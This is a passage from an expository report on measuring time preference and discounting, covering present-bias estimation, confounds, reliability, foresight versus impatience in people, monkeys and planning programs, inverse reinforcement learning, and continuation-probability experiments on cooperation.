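If she chooses equal payments, the left-hand side is 1 whatever the curvature of her utility function, and her weight on a reward in 30 days is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Researchers can estimate β, δ and α from how she changes the split as the exchange rate and dates vary. Many people put everything on one date, and these choices only put a bound on their preferences. Wang and colleagues report that 81 per cent of allocations were all-or-nothing when both payments were certain in one of Andreoni and Sprenger's experiments.

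Large surveys have room for only a few questions. The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues ran with 80,000 people in 76 countries, combines five hypothetical choices between money today and more money in a year with self-rated willingness to give something up now for a later benefit. Falk's group selected the questions by how well they predicted choices in paid experiments. The survey is good for comparing countries, but it does not separate β from δ. Researchers also put hypothetical questions to language models. Cohen and colleagues find little evidence that hypothetical questions give systematically different discount rates from paid ones, though most of the direct comparisons were small.

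In 2012, Burks and colleagues compared how well β and δ from money choices, a survey of impatience, and a waiting task predicted smoking, credit scores, body mass and job success among trainee truck drivers. Each measure had its strengths, but β and δ together predicted these outcomes best overall.

### Separating β from δ

A researcher can separate present bias from steady discounting by adding the same delay to both options. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* did this with two choice lists. Participants chose between a smaller amount now and €160 in a week in one list, and between a smaller amount in one week and €160 in two weeks in the other.

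Suppose someone is indifferent at €136 in the list that starts now and at €152 in the list that starts in a week. In the delayed list, β multiplies both rewards and cancels, so her weekly δ is 152/160, or 0.95. The immediate list gives βδ = 136/160 = 0.85, so β is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. An exponential discounter would have given the same answer in both lists. A hyperbolic discounter who answered €136 in the immediate list would have answered about €139 in the delayed one, so the size of the change also helps to identify the discount function.

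Many studies lengthen the delay of the later reward while keeping the sooner one today, and take a falling discount rate as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. These studies confuse the length of a wait with how far in the future it starts. Cohen and colleagues describe a representative German sample in which people demanded about the same annual return for waiting from now to month 6 as from month 6 to month 12, but a lower annual return for waiting from now to month 12. No discount function of the kinds in this report can produce all three answers. Daniel Read, who named this pattern sub-additivity, found about 40 per cent more discounting when he divided an interval into parts. To test the shape of the curve, researchers should therefore keep the length of the interval fixed and vary when it starts.

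### What else affects the answers

**Curved utility.** An extra dollar may be worth less to someone the more she receives. Suppose the participant in the $80 example gets satisfaction proportional to the square root of the money she receives. Then √80 = D√100, so her true 30-day weight D is 0.89 instead of 0.80, and her k is 0.0039 instead of 0.0083. Sun (2023) points out in *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles* that choices between single payments cannot separate curvature from discounting. People reveal curvature when they prefer a payment on each date to an equally affordable payment on only one.

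One correction is to estimate curvature from choices between gambles. An early Danish study that assumed straight-line utility found an average discount rate of 28 per cent a year, while a later one that corrected for curvature in a similar population found about 10 per cent. But Sun cites evidence that people's curvature over gambles does not correlate with their curvature over time. Convex budgets and Sun's own lists avoid this problem by using only choices over time. Sun's lists compare options such as €20 now plus €20 in a month with a single later payment.

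**Market interest rates.** Someone who can borrow at 20 per cent a year should accept any safe delayed payment that returns more, and borrow if she wants to spend sooner. Her choices would then depend mostly on her borrowing rate and little on her patience. Being indifferent between $80 now and $100 in 30 days implies compound interest of about 1,400 per cent a year, so few people with a credit card can be reasoning this way consistently. Even so, Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens examined answers that 1,194 people gave between 1972 and 1974, and found that the return people demanded fell when their finances improved. Over the whole period it rose by 35 percentage points, which they attribute to inflation and tighter finances more than to growing impatience.

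Recording participants' borrowing and saving rates helps detect this problem but does not remove it. Even when the offered return lies between those rates, a participant may take the earlier payment because she can spend part of it and save the rest for the later date. Rewards that participants cannot save or borrow against work better.

**Doubt about payment.** If a participant thinks any delayed payment has a 10 per cent chance of not arriving, however long the delay, she will multiply the value of every delayed reward by 0.9, which looks exactly like a β of 0.9. If she thinks the risk grows with each day of delay, it looks like a lower δ. Experimenters can ask her how likely she thinks each payment is to arrive, and can pay by the same method on every date so that payment today is no safer or more convenient. Delaying both options makes a fixed doubt apply equally to each, so it no longer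 affects the choice, but this also removes the immediate reward needed to measure β.

**The size of the reward.** People usually demand a higher rate of return on small sums than on large ones. Someone who values $80 now the same as $100 in 30 days may also value $900 now the same as $1,000 in 30 days, which gives a k of 0.0083 for the small sums and 0.0037 for the large ones. Curved utility does not explain this, because it predicts the opposite when people have other income to spend. Researchers can detect the effect by repeating a question with rewards of several sizes, and Kirby's questionnaire allows a separate score for each of its three sizes. To predict cooperation, researchers should use rewards close to the real stakes, because a rate measured with small sums will make people look too impatient to cooperate over large ones.

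Hardisty and colleagues cite two studies in which people were more patient when the amounts on a list ran in descending order. Varying the order between participants reveals this effect and balances it out across a group, but does not correct any one person's score. Wording also affected k in *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, where the typical value for 31 participants was about 0.0051 when the options stated a number of days and 0.0033 when they gave calendar dates.

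None of these corrections accounts for a participant who misjudges how much she will need the money later. Such imperfect foresight can also be mistaken for impatience.

### Money, food and effort

In economic theory, people discount the experiences that money buys, which may not come when the money does. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who smooths her spending over her lifetime would spend only about a cent more a day after a $100 windfall. Receiving the $100 next month instead of now would therefore hardly change when she enjoyed it. Yet nearly 90 per cent of the papers they surveyed assume that people spend each payment as soon as they receive it.

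The evidence mostly contradicts that assumption. Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales offered participants a cheque now or a larger one in two weeks. More than half of those who took the early cheque waited over two weeks to cash it, so their preference for it cannot have come from a plan to spend the money within that time. Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that their model fitted Danish participants' choices best when it assumed that people spent payments at once, but they had also assumed that people immediately spend what they win in gambles.

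Food and effort come closer than money to what the theory describes. Reuben and his co-authors measured steeper discounting for chocolate than for money, and the two rates correlated at only about 0.35. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, then let them choose again, without warning, when it was time to eat. People chose unhealthy snacks 51 per cent of the time in advance and 83 per cent on the day. Because the same people chose at both times, the result shows actual changes of mind, unlike the reversals that Frederick and colleagues report.

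Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated the present-bias parameter β at 0.97 for payments and 0.90 for tedious tasks. Effort is harder to store or trade than cash, although a participant can still offset an hour of dull work by taking the next hour off. A discount rate estimated from money choices may therefore understate the present bias of someone deciding whether to do her share of a joint task.

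### Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, combined 262 measures from 30 publications on discounting of delayed and uncertain rewards. The average correlation between a first and second measurement was 0.67 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72). The correlation was highest for adults, for money and for retests within a month. Average discounting barely changed between measurements. A correlation of 0.67 means that about a third of the variation between people on one occasion does not carry over to the next. This is tolerable for comparing groups but poor for deciding whether one person falls above or below a threshold.

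Longer intervals do not always reduce reliability much. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites Kirby's reliability figures of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. Separate estimates of β and δ can be far less stable. When Meier and Sprenger tested low- and middle-income people twice, a year apart, the correlations were 0.36 for β and 0.25 for δ. Using β to predict whether a person will put off cooperating therefore means relying on an especially noisy estimate.

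### How well discount rates predict behaviour

Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023), in *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, gave 1,308 Americans twelve money choices on two occasions four and a half months apart. They counted how often each person chose to wait, and compared the count with 36 behaviours that participants reported. These are some of the correlations:

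| Behaviour | Correlation with patience |
|---|---|
| Paying off the credit card in full | 0.31 |
| Accumulating wealth | 0.24 |
| Reaching a high level of education | 0.16 |
| Saving a high share of income | 0.15 |
| Not smoking or chewing tobacco | 0.12 |
| Flossing | 0.11 |
| Not overeating | 0.00 |
| Actively exercising | −0.01 |

Patience had a statistically significant link with 20 of the 36 behaviours, but the median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.07, which corresponds to half a per cent of the variation between people. Correcting for measurement noise raised the median only to 0.10, so noise explains little of the weakness. Patience ranked around the middle of the 16 predictors that Bartels and colleagues tested, and age, extraversion and an impulsiveness questionnaire all did better. Researchers who study time preference tended to overestimate the links, expecting an average correlation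 of 0.11.

Discount rates correlate more strongly with combined measures of behaviour than with single behaviours, because the causes specific to each behaviour partly cancel out. Bartels and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 for an index of financial behaviour, 0.16 for health and 0.15 for personal prudence. In *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, a study of 555 people, no single behaviour correlated with the discount rate at more than 0.28, while combined measures reached 0.38. Cohen and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in economic behaviour that involves a trade-off over time.

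The links between measured discount rates and everyday behavior may be weak partly because of the questions asked. *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices* (Mansell, Li and Hardisty, 2024) suggests that laboratory choices have the wrong structure for predicting such behavior. An experiment usually offers a choice between two gains, whereas exercise requires effort now for a benefit later.

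Studies that follow people over time provide better evidence that discounting comes before the behaviour. *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* reports results from the Kirby questionnaire for 1,668 young people between the ages of 14 and 22. Those who discounted more steeply were more likely to start smoking occasionally, but not to move on to daily smoking, and smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. In a Swedish study of about 12,000 people, Bart Golsteyn and colleagues found that 13-year-olds who said they would prefer about $130 now to $1,300 in five years later had lower earnings, less education and a higher risk of early death. Differences in patience may not have caused these outcomes. People who score higher on cognitive tests also tend to make more patient money choices, and a child may have learned to distrust a promise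 of money in five years from circumstances that also harm her prospects.

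## Telling impatience apart from poor foresight and unknown goals

Suppose an office worker turns down an evening course that would raise her pay in three years. She may not care much about what she earns then. She may care but not know that the course would raise her pay. Or she may know about the raise but hate evening classes. An observer who assumes that she foresaw the raise and had nothing against the classes will attribute the whole refusal to impatience, and will overestimate her discount rate if either assumption is wrong.

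Money questionnaires avoid much of the risk of confusing impatience with poor foresight or unknown goals, because they state both payments and nearly everyone wants money. The risk is greater when researchers estimate a discount rate from ordinary behaviour, or from the behaviour of an animal or a program.

### Patient agents who look impatient

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent who gives every date the same weight but cannot see the future clearly. Before choosing, she imagines each payoff and estimates its value. Her estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error that tends to be larger for more distant payoffs. For a payoff t periods away, the variance of the error is nt, where n is the variance each period adds.

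She also has a prior, meaning what she knows about payoffs of this kind before she thinks about a particular one. Suppose that they average zero, counting bad outcomes as well as good ones, and have a variance of v. An estimate far above zero then probably owes something to a lucky error, so she should shade it towards zero. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves, her best forecast is the estimate multiplied by

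D(t) = v/(v + nt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = n/v.

D(t) is the share of the variation in her estimates that comes from real differences between payoffs. Because the errors average out, her forecast of a payoff worth u is D(t)u on average. She therefore acts as if she discounted hyperbolically, with α in place of k, although she doesn't prefer getting things sooner for its own sake.

With α = 0.1, she perceives a payoff one period away as 91 per cent of its actual value, one ten periods away as 50 per cent, and one a hundred periods away as 9 per cent. She will typically take 7 today over 12 in ten periods, because the 12 looks like 6. She also changes her mind like a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose she can have 10 in period 10 or 11.5 in period 12. From period 0 these look like 5.0 and 5.2, so she plans to wait for the 11.5. In period 10 she sees the 10 accurately, but the 11.5 looks like 9.6,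 so she takes the 10.

Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits an ordinary discounting model to such choices will recover D(t) exactly. Observing more choices of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

In this model, the discount rate measures foresight. An agent who imagines the payoff four separate times and averages the results cuts her error variance to a quarter, which lowers her α from 0.1 to 0.025. A payoff ten periods away then keeps 80 per cent of its value instead of 50. If she also has a true time preference, the weight becomes δᵗ/(1 + αt). A weight near 1 at a long delay would then require both concern for the future and precise forecasts, while a low weight could come from lacking either.

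This reading can fail because α depends on v as well as n, so an agent with the same errors looks more patient where payoffs vary more. Quadrupling v lowers α as much as averaging four estimates does. The reading also holds only if the agent allows correctly for her own errors. A forecaster who takes every noisy estimate at face value will, on average, value a payoff of 12 at 12 however far away it is. She would show no discounting, and only the scatter in her choices would reveal her errors.

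Delay can raise a payoff's apparent value if the prior is not centred on zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's illustrations, the prior mean is 1 and α is again 0.1. At ten periods, a payoff of 3 looks like 2, but a payoff of 0.5 looks like 0.75. Under ordinary discounting, postponing a benefit never makes it more attractive, so a case like this would point to poor foresight rather than impatience.

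Not knowing the size of a risk can produce the same curve as noisy forecasts. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider an agent who knows that a payoff may vanish at a constant rate but does not know the rate. If her beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per period, she gives a payoff t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t), the same as the noisy forecaster does. But she lowers her estimate of the risk with every period that the payoff survives. By period 10, she gives a payoff two periods away a weight of 1/1.1, while the noisy forecaster still gives it 1/1.2. She therefore values the 11.5 at about 10.5 and sticks to her plan to wait.

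People can also go wrong when the question states every amount and date. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to value delayed payments, and also to value immediate payments that "shrank" by 4 per cent a given number of times. For example, $50 shrunk twelve times is worth $30.64. Participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. Their answers followed a hyperbolic pattern with an apparent β of 0.85, even though these payments involved no delay. People's answers on the two tasks correlated at 0.34. In a separate group of 645 people who valued delayed payments, those who felt sure of their answers discounted almost exponentially.

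Calculation errors therefore probably account for much of the hyperbolic shape in money studies. This doesn't mean that people have no time preference, since the confident participants discounted too. Enke and colleagues find that this error doesn't affect estimates of present bias made by adding the same delay to both options, as in the two-list method for separating β from δ.

### Tests that separate the explanations

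Noisy forecasts and time preferences can lead to the same choices, but they respond differently when something about the choice changes:

| Change | Steady time preference | Present bias | Noisy forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time to think | No effect | No effect if the early reward is still immediate | More patience |
| Better information about the later payoff | No effect on someone who already knew | No effect on someone who already knew | More patience, if she had underrated the payoff |
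| Experience of similar choices | No effect | No effect, unless she learns to guard against herself | More patience |
| A chance to pay to bind herself in advance | Declines | Accepts if she expects to change her mind | Declines |

*Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) tested whether people choose more patiently when they learn their options some time before deciding. In one experiment, some participants immediately decided how to divide a task between now and later, while others had an hour to think first. Those who waited chose more patiently. A field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also found that waiting periods made choices less myopic. Neither exponential discounting nor present bias predicts this effect, because the early option is equally close for both groups when they choose.

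An hour's wait might also let an impulse fade without improving anyone's forecast. But among those who had to wait, people with a greater capacity for processing information were relatively more patient, which favours the forecasting explanation.

Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer told older American workers how much their Social Security payments would grow if they retired later. Over the next year, their labour supply rose by four percentage points. Some of these workers must have underestimated the benefit of waiting, because the information would not have changed the behaviour of anyone who already knew the figures and didn't care. We can learn little from the size of the effect about how patient the other workers were.

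**Experience.** Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people procrastinate less on tasks they have done before, and that they choose more patiently when asked about an investment than when asked about an unfamiliar offer of money now or later. In a study by Elsa Addessi and colleagues, capuchin monkeys and young children became more impatient when abstract tokens stood for several rewards each, but adults, who have had years of practice with symbols, did not. Discount rates measured in different areas of life also correlate only weakly, which suggests that they don't all reflect one underlying preference.

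Someone who knows she is present-biased has a reason to pay for commitment, meaning a restriction on her own later choices. A noisy forecaster has no such reason, because she expects to know more later. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that participants in experiments usually want it only weakly and will pay little or nothing for it. But people who are present-biased without realising it won't pay either, so we cannot use low demand to distinguish them from poor forecasters.

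High demand for commitment would be better evidence, though some participants may accept commitment out of confusion. It is hard to explain why the executive students set themselves early deadlines, at the risk of a penalty, if they had no self-control problem. The same person can have both poor foresight and present bias.

If more intelligent people imagine the future more accurately, they should discount less. Shamosh and Gray (2008) found in a meta-analysis, *Delay discounting and intelligence*, that more intelligent people do tend to discount less. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues investigated whether working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, might explain the link.

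The correlation between intelligence and lower discounting fits the forecasting explanation, but it would also appear if intelligent people made fewer arithmetic errors, had easier access to credit or cared more about the future. Most of these studies use questions that state the later reward, so people need to forecast less to answer them. A better test would compare these questions with tasks in which people have to work out the later reward themselves. If foresight explains the correlation, it should be stronger in the second kind of task.

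Experiments that interfere with thinking avoid some of these problems, because they compare people who differ only in the interference. People who have to keep something else in mind while choosing tend to become more impatient, and Frank Schilbach found that people who cut down on alcohol became more patient. But distraction and alcohol probably weaken self-control as well as foresight.

### Monkeys that are patient in one task and not in another

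Animals usually look extremely impatient in the laboratory. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys a standard choice between a small drink soon and a larger one later. The fitted values of k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a delay of only 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved a drink's value.

Another possible explanation is that the monkeys misread the timing of the task. The computer added a wait after the drink so that each trial lasted six seconds whichever drink the monkey chose, and a one-second gap followed. If the choice is between 97 microlitres after one second and 175 after four, always choosing the larger drink brings in 25 microlitres a second, and always choosing the smaller one brings in 14. But a monkey that did not notice the added wait would expect the next trial to start one second after the drink. The smaller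 drink would then seem to bring in about 49 microlitres a second and the larger one 35, so the monkey would take the smaller drink even if it were perfectly patient.

In the same sessions, the monkeys did a foraging task that also made them trade off drinks against delays. A monkey could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but the drink started at 333 microlitres and shrank by about 22 microlitres each time. It could also leave, wait up to 12.8 seconds without a drink, and start again with a full-sized one. A steep discounter should stay too long, because it gives little weight to the drinks that come after the wait.

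Blanchard and Hayden used each monkey's k to predict when it would leave a patch. All four left much earlier than predicted, close to the time that would maximise their total intake. After the researchers removed extreme trials, three of the four stayed slightly too long, so the monkeys may have discounted a little. The monkeys did not stay measurably longer on days when their k was higher.

Lack of practice can't explain the gap. Three of the monkeys already had extensive training in the sooner-or-later task, and the fourth completed 10,067 practice trials. Blanchard and Hayden argue that monkeys don't grasp the added wait unless a special cue draws attention to it. Comparing the two tasks doesn't prove this, since it shows only that k from one task fails to predict behaviour in the other. But it does mean that researchers should be wary of using an animal's k to predict how it would cooperate.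 *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) found in two experiments that people also made better decisions in a foraging format than in a sooner-or-later one.

### An agent that looks five steps ahead

Some agents predict perfectly up to a point and predict nothing beyond it. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead are roughly like this. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this bounded planning and represent it by a discount function that equals 1 up to some step and 0 after it.

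Suppose an agent has a discount factor δ of 0.99 per step but sees only five steps ahead. It can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 3 units in ten steps. The later reward is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰, or 2.71, to the agent now, so it should accept. But it sees only the immediate loss, and refuses. An observer who assumes the agent saw the later reward will conclude that 3δ¹⁰ is less than 1, which puts δ below (1/3)^(1/10), or 0.896. The observer would then estimate the agent's effective discounting horizon, 1/(1 − δ), at less than ten steps when it is actually 100.

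The observer could discover the mistake by raising the return. An agent that really had a discount factor of 0.89 would refuse a return of 3 in ten steps but accept 1,000, which would be worth 312 to it. The agent with the short view would refuse any sum that arrived in ten steps. The observer could also move the return of 3 closer. The agent with the short view would refuse it at six steps and accept it at five, where its value would be 2.85. The agent with a discount factor of 0.89 would accept it at any delay up to nine steps.

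The observer could also tell the agent that paying 1 will bring 3 in ten steps. If the agent can use that information, it no longer has to search for the consequence, and it accepts. A money questionnaire would therefore correctly measure the agent's δ as 0.99 but not detect the five-step limit.

Cooperation may require less foresight than one would expect. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 sees only one round ahead and plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) against a partner it knows to follow grim trigger. Defecting now is worth 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 5.99. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round is worth 3 + 0.99 × 5 = 7.95, so the agent cooperates and plans to defect next time. But each time the next round comes, the agent can see one round further, makes the same calculation and cooperates again, so it never defects.

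In general, this agent puts off defecting when R + δT is at least T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A player who can see the whole game has the same threshold, so steady cooperation with this partner is poor evidence of long foresight. Cooperation would be better evidence if the punishment came late. If the partner took ten rounds to discover a defection, an agent that saw five rounds ahead would defect at once, however patient it was.

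### Inaccurate models and short horizons

A short planning horizon can also be a sensible response to poor knowledge. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies programs that estimate a model of their surroundings from data and then compute the best plan for that model. It distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is used to score how well a plan does in reality, from the planning discount factor, which the program uses to compute the plan. Planning with the evaluation factor gives the best plan if the model is perfect, but if the model is inaccurate, a lower planning factor can produce a plan that scores better, even though the score still gives full weight to later rewards.

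For example, a model built from few observations may contain a nonexistent route to a large reward fifty steps away. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives that reward a weight of 0.61 and may pursue it. With a factor of 0.9, the weight is 0.005, and the planner is much more likely to ignore it.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. When the planning factor is 0, the best plan is always to take the highest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts about later situations. As the factor rises, more plans could be the best one, depending on the model. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible plans, and at a high enough factor at least 256 of them would be optimal under some model. The planner then has many more chances to pick a plan that only looks good because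 of accidents in the data.

The researchers prove a two-part upper limit on how much a planner can lose. The part due to neglecting later rewards shrinks to zero as the planning factor γ approaches the evaluation factor. The part due to model errors shrinks as data accumulate, but it grows with γ at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. The best planning factor therefore usually lies between zero and the evaluation factor, and rises with the amount of data.

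In simulations on 1,000 randomly generated problems, real performance first improved and then got worse as the planning factor rose. The best factor was higher when the planner had more observations of each action. *POMRL* (2022), a later study of planners that learn across related tasks, finds that planners that start with better prior knowledge lose less performance and can also use a higher factor.

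More recent programs face the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a trained program planned and changed nothing else. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 per cent worse than at the program's usual setting, because prediction errors had built up over the steps.

A well-tuned planner's planning factor gives some indication of how good its model is. But a designer can also give a factor of 0.99 to a program with a terrible model, so to judge the program's foresight, an observer would have to check whether the distant rewards it works towards arrive.

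### When the goals are unknown

In all these examples, the observer knows what each payoff is worth to the agent. Without that knowledge, the observer may learn nothing about the discount factor from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent of the time. It may be heading for something valuable far down the left-hand road, or it may just like turning left. Economists often model such behaviour by adding a random element to the value of each option. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the option's value. That value is the immediate reward plus δ times the expected value of what follows.

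We can set the agent's immediate reward for each option, at every junction, to the logarithm of the probability that it chooses that option. At this junction, it gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, for turning left and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for turning right. In this model, the value of reaching a junction is the logarithm of the sum of the options' exponentiated values, which here is ln(0.8 + 0.2) = 0. Every other junction is also worth zero, so δ always multiplies zero. These rewards therefore reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly whether δ is 0, 0.5 or 0.99.

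*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this construction to compare courses of action without knowing the true rewards. It treats the discount factor as known, because choices alone do not reveal it. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that for any discount factor, some set of rewards fits the observed choices perfectly. Economists who study real decisions therefore often assume a value such as 0.95.

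To estimate the factor, they need something that changes the future payoff without changing the present one. Suppose the office worker can take a shorter course that pays a bonus next month, and she is just willing to take it when the bonus is $100. If her dislike of the classes is equivalent to losing c dollars, then c = 100δ. A monthly δ of 0.5 and a dislike of $50 fit this, and so do 0.9 and $90. Her employer then raises the bonus to $120, and the most she will pay up front to take the course is $18, so c + 18 = 120δ. Subtracting the first equation leaves 18 = 20δ, so δ is 0.9 and c is $90.

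The calculation assumes that her dislike of the classes is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) describes a real case that Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied in American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who looked ahead would start cutting back as she approached $2,510, before the price rose, while one who ignored the future would cut back only afterwards.

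Such a restriction does not always identify a single discount factor. Abbring and Daljord give an example with two options and three situations in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95, with effective horizons of about 1.5 and 20 periods, fit the same choices equally well. Both can fit because the discount factor affects the value of each future situation as well as the weight the agent gives it. The agent may be giving little weight to a large difference in future value, or a lot of weight to a small one.

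Further assumptions can narrow the possibilities:

- If the effects of a choice disappear after one period, as when someone replaces a machine and starts afresh, the restriction can identify a single factor. If they last for several periods, there are at most as many solutions as periods.
- If several exclusion restrictions hold, the true factor must satisfy all of them, which may rule out the others.
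- If the problem has a known last period, choices in that period reveal the rewards, because no future remains. Choices in the period before can then reveal the discount factor.
- If the researcher assumes a particular formula for the rewards, that can be enough on its own, but the answer then depends on the formula.

An agent with present bias has two unknown parameters, so researchers need even more information. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions, one for the second-to-last period and one for the period before that.

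All of these methods separate impatience from unknown goals, but not from poor foresight. Abbring and Daljord assume that agents correctly anticipate the results of their actions. A patient who had never heard of the jump in drug prices would keep spending until it happened, just like one who knew about it and did not care. To tell the two patients apart, researchers would have to ask patients what they expected, or tell some of them about the jump and see who changed their behaviour.

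### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design programs to learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with the economists' and finds that the two fields independently arrived at very similar models. Both fields also have the difficulty that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

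The method can still be very useful. Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as distance, traffic and scenery, and its route recommendations improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Predicting the next trip doesn't require knowing whether someone avoids a road because she dislikes it or because she expects a traffic jam. Her reason matters once circumstances change, such as when the road gets an extra lane.

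Most of these programs assume that people discount exponentially, and Skalse and Abate show how that assumption can fail. In their example, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (value −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

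No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy a membership and not use it. A program that assumed exponential discounting would have to explain her behaviour some other way. It might infer that she likes owning memberships, and then recommend more of them. If she had predicted that she would go home, she would not have bought the membership, so the same goals and discount function can lead to different behaviour depending on how well she predicts herself.

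Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, an observer cannot work out what would be best for a non-exponential discounter from her behaviour, because it does not contain enough information about her rewards. This is true even with unlimited observations and the correct discount function. Schultheis and colleagues instead estimate the parameters of a discount function from an agent's decisions. They tested their method on two simulated problems where they could set the agent's rewards themselves, which an observer of real people cannot do.

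## Experiments that change how much the future counts

Inferring an agent's discount factor from its behaviour requires assumptions about its goals and foresight. An experimenter can avoid most of these assumptions by varying how much the future counts and measuring how cooperation changes. If she assigns people to conditions at random, differences in their goals and foresight should average out.

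### The chance of another round

The usual method is to vary the continuation probability. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced it in 1978. Their participants played one repeated prisoner's dilemma per condition against a programmed opponent, and first-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.105 to 36 per cent at 0.895. When they repeated the experiment in 1983, cooperation peaked at the middle probability, so a longer expected future did not reliably increase cooperation.

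Dal Bó and Fréchette suspected that these participants had too little practice. They pooled 15 later papers in which people played at least seven repeated games under the same conditions. The data covered 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. From these they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

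| | Continuation probability 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, one game | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Pooled data, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Pooled data, seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Pooled data, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Moving from the lowest probability to the highest adds less than 14 percentage points in the first game but 61 in the fifteenth. The fifteenth-game estimates rest on only 1,030 people, because many experiments were shorter. But the seventh-game estimates include every combination, and the gap is already 39 points there.

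The effect of experience on cooperation depends on how likely the game is to continue. Between the first game and the fifteenth, cooperation falls by 29 points when the game will probably end at once and rises by 19 points when it will probably continue. Poor foresight could explain this, since newcomers may not see how defecting will hurt them later until they have experienced it a few times. But participants also learn how others behave, which changes what they can expect from cooperating. The pooled data do not separate these two kinds of learning.

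A higher continuation probability also makes games longer, so length alone might explain why people cooperate more. In 2005 Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a known, fixed length and the same expected number of rounds. People cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain, as the theory predicts. Other researchers made a similar comparison using a game in which people contribute to a common fund, and found no difference in the average contribution.

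The thresholds derived earlier explain part of the variation between experiments. By the fifteenth game, 17 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 53 per cent did where it could. Sorting the same games by whether cooperation was risk dominant divides them slightly more sharply, with 20 per cent cooperating where it was not and 63 per cent where it was, though more than a third of people still defected above this threshold.

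Cooperation depends heavily on how far the continuation probability lies above the risk-dominance threshold. Three of the combinations had a continuation probability of 0.875, and cooperation was risk-dominant in all three. In the seventh game, first-round cooperation was 86 per cent in the combination with a threshold of 0.4, and 30 and 35 per cent in the two with a threshold of 0.8. By the fifteenth game, cooperation rose steeply with the distance above the threshold and had no detectable relation to the distance below it. Doubling the weight of the future may therefore have a large effect on cooperation or none, depending on where the game started relative to the threshold.

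### Paying by the week or by the month

Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, objected that experiments of this kind do not test impatience. Participants are usually paid for every round at the end of the session, so the payoff from round ten arrives no later than the payoff from round one. Raising the continuation probability makes later rounds more likely but does not make their payoffs arrive any sooner. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent a year therefore has no reason to play differently from someone who discounts at 500 per cent.

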